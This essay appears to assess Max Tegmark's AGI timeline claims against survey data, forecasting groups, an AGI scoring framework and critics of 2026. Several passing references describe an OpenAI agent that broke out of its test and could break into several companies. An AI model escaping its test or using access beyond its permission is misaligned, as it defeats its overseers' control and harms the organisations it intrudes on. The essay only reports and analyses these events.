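Tegmark tells audiences not to believe these companies when they say they can keep AI under control. In *The Hopium Wars* he compared them to sellers of tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline, who had played down the risks of their products. It seems odd, then, that he passes on their timelines without a warning. Companies profit from persuading people that their product will soon be enormously powerful, as well as that it is safe, so someone who discounts their safety claims because of the money should also discount their timelines.

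Tegmark has answered a version of this objection that concerned danger rather than dates. In 2024 he wrote that some readers might dismiss the leaders' warnings about losing control of AI as hype for investors. He replied that the same conflict of interest did not apply to the investors themselves, to Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, or to whistleblowers who had risked their stock options. The investors and Sutskever are poor examples, because people who own shares in an AI company profit from hype about it, and Sutskever had founded his own AI company a few months earlier. Hinton, Bengio and the whistleblowers are much better witnesses. Applied to timelines, the reply would be that leaders' dates deserve attention when people with less to gain give similar ones.

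In July 2026 Tegmark mentioned a group that comes close to meeting that condition. More than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Tegmark said he had read almost all the signatories' comments, and that many of them thought people were two years from losing control. Employees who own shares in their companies have little financial reason to ask for a slowdown. But people who expect trouble soon are the most likely to sign such a letter, so their comments are not reliable evidence of what the typical employee thinks.

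Tegmark's use of the forecasts can also be defended even if the leaders are wrong. He mostly quotes them when arguing for regulation. If a company tells investors that it will build a machine better than people at everything within two years, a government can reasonably demand a safety plan on the same schedule. If the company replies that the date was only marketing, it admits to misleading its investors. Tegmark can quote the forecasts as statements of intent in this way while distrusting the people who make them. This defence doesn't apply when a journalist asks how close AGI is and he answers with only the leaders' dates. Listeners will take those dates as evidence of when AGI will arrive, so he should have added that the people giving them were raising money.

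### Forecasters outside the companies

Researchers in the largest survey gave much later dates. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. They put a 10% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. They put a 50% chance on machines being able to take over every human occupation by 2116.

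The 2047 median is the same year that participants at FLI's Asilomar conference gave in 2017, but this is a coincidence, because the groups and the questions differed. Opinion had shifted in the meantime, as AI Impacts' own median was more than a decade later in its 2022 survey.

The survey is a useful check on leaders' forecasts from that time. When Amodei spoke of two or three years, the typical researcher expected to wait twenty-four, though for AI that could do far more than hold a good conversation. It is a poor check on what leaders said in 2026, because the respondents had not yet seen models trained to reason at length or agents that could work for hours on their own. Some of them would surely give earlier dates now.

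More recent forecasts from outside the companies are much closer to the leaders'. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its forecasters expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the forecaster who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, is one of the whistleblowers Tegmark had in mind. In 2024 he risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

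Other forecasters also brought their dates forward that month. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, and the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

These groups sell no AI models, so their forecasts support Tegmark's July summary better than anything he cited in it. But the forecasts still depend partly on information from the companies. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and outsiders can learn about that only from what the laboratory publishes or its employees reveal. If that estimate is too high, the company leaders and these groups could be wrong for the same reason.

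In a debate that Patel published in late November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, more than a decade later than most of the dates Tegmark quotes. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, so he too would benefit if investors expected AGI soon, which makes his later date more credible. Yet he also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. That chance is high enough to support Tegmark's case for regulation, which depends only on a serious chance of an early arrival.

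## His estimates in 2025 and 2026, and how they have held up

Most of the dates that Tegmark quotes come from other people, but in October 2025 he co-authored a paper that scored how close AI models were to AGI. He was still quoting its results in July 2026. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in mental work as a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors included both Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is close.

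### How the score works

"A Definition of AGI" bases its scoring on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, gives each 10 points and divides those points among narrower skills. For example, on-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for picking up a rule that the tester never states. A model's AGI score is the sum of its points, so 100% requires full marks in everything. The score doesn't cover physical skills or the specialised knowledge needed for particular jobs.

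| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
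| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4. Thirteen of those points came from mathematics and reasoning, twelve from handling images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and five from reading, writing and general knowledge.

GPT-5's worst failure was in storing new memories. Both models scored zero on this part, which asks questions that any colleague could answer, such as what address someone mentioned earlier in the day, or how the draft of a novel they read yesterday ended. GPT-5 also earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. One test question asks about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that he never fought. GPT-5 lost most of its speed points because it was slow with images, sound and a mouse pointer, though it could read, write and do sums quickly.

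Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the total could mislead, since a model that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommended publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compared a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison fits poorly with adding up points, because if the weakest ability sets the limit, a model's lowest score matters most. The lowest score was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

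Developers had found ways around the missing memory. They let models read a very long text at once, such as all the code for a program, and connected them to search tools to look up facts. The authors called such workarounds "contortions" and cautioned that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They expected that reading long texts would not make up for missing memory on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The OpenAI agent that broke out of its test in 2026 had by then worked on one task for four and a half days, so the workarounds may work on longer tasks than the authors thought.

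### Extending the line

In his July 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Tegmark said that GPT-4 was "27% of the way there" and GPT-5 57%. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the figure rose 30 points in 29 months, or about one point a month. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 more months, and a model would reach 100% in early 2029. That is well within the range he gave for the company leaders' forecasts, which ran to 2031.

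The calculation is fragile because any two points lie on a straight line. It also wrongly assumes that gains in one ability can stand in for gains in another. Mathematics and reading and writing supplied ten of the thirty points gained, but GPT-5 already had full marks in them, so those scores cannot rise further. More than half of the missing points, 23 of 43, are for storing memories, retrieving them, and speed, where GPT-5 had made no progress since GPT-4. If each ability kept improving at its own past rate until it reached ten points, the total would be about 74% in early 2029 and would never reach 100%.

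Progress could just as well be faster than the line. An ability that has scored zero for years may jump once somebody finds a method that works, and storing memories alone is worth ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a small add-on module that keeps adjusting a model's internal settings as it gains experience. Speed may improve just through faster handling of images and sound, without any new idea.

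Reasoning has already improved sharply. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the goal in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. In March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, according to Harvey's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between moves. But GPT-5 had only three points left to gain for reasoning in the AGI score, so even a perfect result would raise that score very little.

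Scores for later models would settle much of this, but they are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's web page. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November that uses the same ten abilities, takes its scores from the original table. Anyone can grade a newer model using the published task descriptions, but these are not a fixed exam, so two graders could reach different totals.

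The nearest substitute is an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on it in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The index rose by about 0.9 points a month until November and about 1.4 a month after that. Nobody can convert these points into AGI points, but they show that Tegmark's 57% was out of date by July, when he called GPT-5 "the latest". On the straight line, the best model would have reached about 68% by then.

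In the paper, Tegmark and his 32 co-authors also predicted that the remaining obstacles, above all hallucinations and continual learning, made a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year", that is, before October 2026. The prediction is cautious, but it has a date and a clear test, and it has almost certainly held.

### His own words

Tegmark's other statements from these two years are harder to check. In June 2025 he told Jan Jekielek of Epoch TV, in *Can We Prevent AI Superintelligence From Controlling Us?*, that "we're much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it. His judgement gives no date for either, so it could be true whether AGI was two years away or forty.

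In January 2026, at an event in Davos with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Tegmark said, "Most serious technical people I know have stopped talking about decades from now." This is a guarded report of other people's views. As president of an institute that campaigns about advanced AI, he knows many people who expect it soon, and he can discount those who don't by not counting them as "serious". The remark is entirely believable as a description of his own circle, but it is no substitute for a survey.

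In the July interview, Tegmark's own assessment was that AGI did not yet exist, while the dates came from the company leaders. He then made a conditional prediction that once AI is better than any human at making AI, one model will build the next "at a crazy rapid pace", and people might lose control. He made another conditional argument in October, when he spoke to the cosmologist Brian Keating. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, he argued that if superintelligent robots ran the planet and people had no say in their decisions, people would sooner or later get in their way. His example was robots that want to cover California with data centres and find houses there. The summary includes no date for any of this.

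The same month, the New York Post published a video of Tegmark debating the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. According to Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, they disagreed about whether the OpenAI agent's escape was a case of rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Their disagreement matters for deciding who is to blame, but hardly for estimating when AGI will arrive, because an agent that can break into several companies has the same skills either way.

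Tegmark did not commit to a year in any of these conversations. Part of the reason may be his objection, raised since 2018, that asking what will happen turns people into bystanders. "We are creating this future," he said in July, and he compared the usual attitude to eating popcorn while waiting for the film. Unlike an eclipse, which will come on its date whatever anyone does, AGI will come only if companies keep building larger data centres and training new models in them, and governments keep letting them.

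The dates he passes on are therefore best read as conditional too, as estimates of when AGI would arrive if the race continued. He wants the race to stop. In the same interview he called for a "red line" forbidding recursive self-improvement, and for safety standards that AI companies, like drug companies, would have to meet before releasing a product. If governments did this and no AGI existed in 2031, the forecasts would not have been wrong.

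This condition is reasonable, and most forecasters of AGI attach a similar one. It makes Tegmark's predictions hard to refute, because almost any delay could be attributed to regulation or caution. Amodei called in 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier", but the race continued and new models kept arriving up to December, so it is fair to test the older predictions without allowing for such a delay.

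### The three-year remark falls due

One of those predictions reaches its target date in December 2026. In late 2023, Tegmark reported Metaculus's forecast that "weak AGI" was three years away. Longterm Wiki lists this as his own estimate for AGI.

As a forecast of AGI, it has failed unless AGI arrives before the end of the month, which looks very unlikely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September that "AGI has arrived". But AGI Society pointed out that neither he nor OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had made a similar claim, had given a definition or a test.

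The forecast that Metaculus users actually made, which was for weak AGI, looks much better. A system had to pass only four tests to qualify. Models mastered school mathematics long ago, as GPT-5's full marks show, and current models solve pronoun puzzles easily. The old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* is the least certain item, because Metaculus requires a single general system, not a program built for games. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires a model to work out a strange game by playing it, suggest that a general system can now pass this test, or very nearly can. Three years was a good guess for weak AGI, and Tegmark was right to tell people in 2023 to stop treating it as a distant prospect.

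### Great proofs and ordinary work

AI has now passed the test Tegmark proposed in 2018 for being close to AGI, which was to produce a proof as hard as that of Fermat's Last Theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture was a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

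In the same month Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), a test of six recent models on tasks from its own office. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

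Tegmark defined AGI in *Life 3.0* as AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. AGI has not arrived by that definition, given these results, whatever current AI can prove. The answer is less clear under his looser 2023 definition, which requires only "most intellectual tasks", including AI development. The Epoch test still counts against AGI having arrived, because the weaknesses it found are in research.

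The proofs and the office tasks make little difference to the AGI score. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing. The score deliberately leaves out professional know-how, and most well-educated adults would also fall short of Epoch's standard for office tasks without preparation. A model could raise its score far more by being able to remember things like last week's grocery list. This is odd but defensible, since the authors wanted to know whether AI has the whole range of abilities that people take for granted. They rejected purely economic definitions, noting that the iPhone also earned billions without being generally intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used one such definition, under which AGI is an AI that can earn $100 billion in profit.

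The paper's definition of "Recursive AI" is rarely quoted, but it may be the most important line for Tegmark's warnings. It describes AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without people. Hendrycks and colleagues listed it separately from AGI and wrote that it might arrive before or after AGI. When Tegmark explains the danger, he usually says that AGI will come first and then improve itself. If an AI with poor memory and slow visual processing can still do the research, the runaway process he fears could begin at a score well below 100%, and the straight-line projection of early 2029 would be no guide to when it starts.

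### The critics of 2026

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport responded to a wave of alarm from Anthropic employees in September 2026 with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He stated flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. Even if he is right, AGI in Tegmark's present sense might still be near, because matching a well-educated adult is a far smaller achievement than surpassing everybody.

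Six researchers, including Hattiangadi and Dubhashi, went further on timing in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), calling the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They were criticizing a paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, which predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and that superhuman AI will follow rapidly. They argued that writing and debugging code is far from enough, because progress also depends on factors such as model design, hardware, data and training environments, and a bottleneck in any one of them could hold up the rest. Progress might also require an insight from cognitive science that is still missing, they said.

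This is a serious objection, and Epoch's results support it. Models that stick with their first idea and can't pick out the important finding are not yet good researchers, however much code they write. But the objection is an argument for uncertainty, and Hattiangadi and colleagues concluded from it that any rational estimate of the risk of catastrophe must be "vanishingly slim". If we don't know how many obstacles remain, we can't conclude that there are many. Tegmark made this point in 2017 with his analogy of the explorer in the mountains, and it applies to confident sceptics as well as confident optimists.

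They also argued that nobody knows how to build AGI, because anyone who did would have built it already. That argument would have applied to every invention just before it first worked. They doubted that machines could find out what their makers can't, but the engineers who trained OpenAI's model did not know how to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. This shows that the makers' ignorance is no barrier in principle, but it doesn't show that models will redesign themselves by 2028, because a proof is easier to check than a new design for an AI.

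The six ranked climate change above AGI as a threat, and cited forecasts that AI will use 3% of the world's energy by 2030. In *Time*, Tegmark had ranked AGI higher. His ranking depended on AGI arriving within about twenty years, which is easier to believe now than in 2023. But warming is already under way and does not depend on a breakthrough.

Etzioni's best-known argument about timing dates from 2016, when he surveyed AI experts about superintelligence. Most of them placed it more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and he inferred that they did not see it as a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, asked why a catastrophe should be ignored because most experts think it is more than 25 years off. It added that his own figures could have supported the headline that 75% of experts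 thought superintelligent AI inevitable. The 25-year horizon has since become a weaker reason to dismiss the threat. Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters of 2026, expects full automation in about 2040, a year before Etzioni's 25 years run out.
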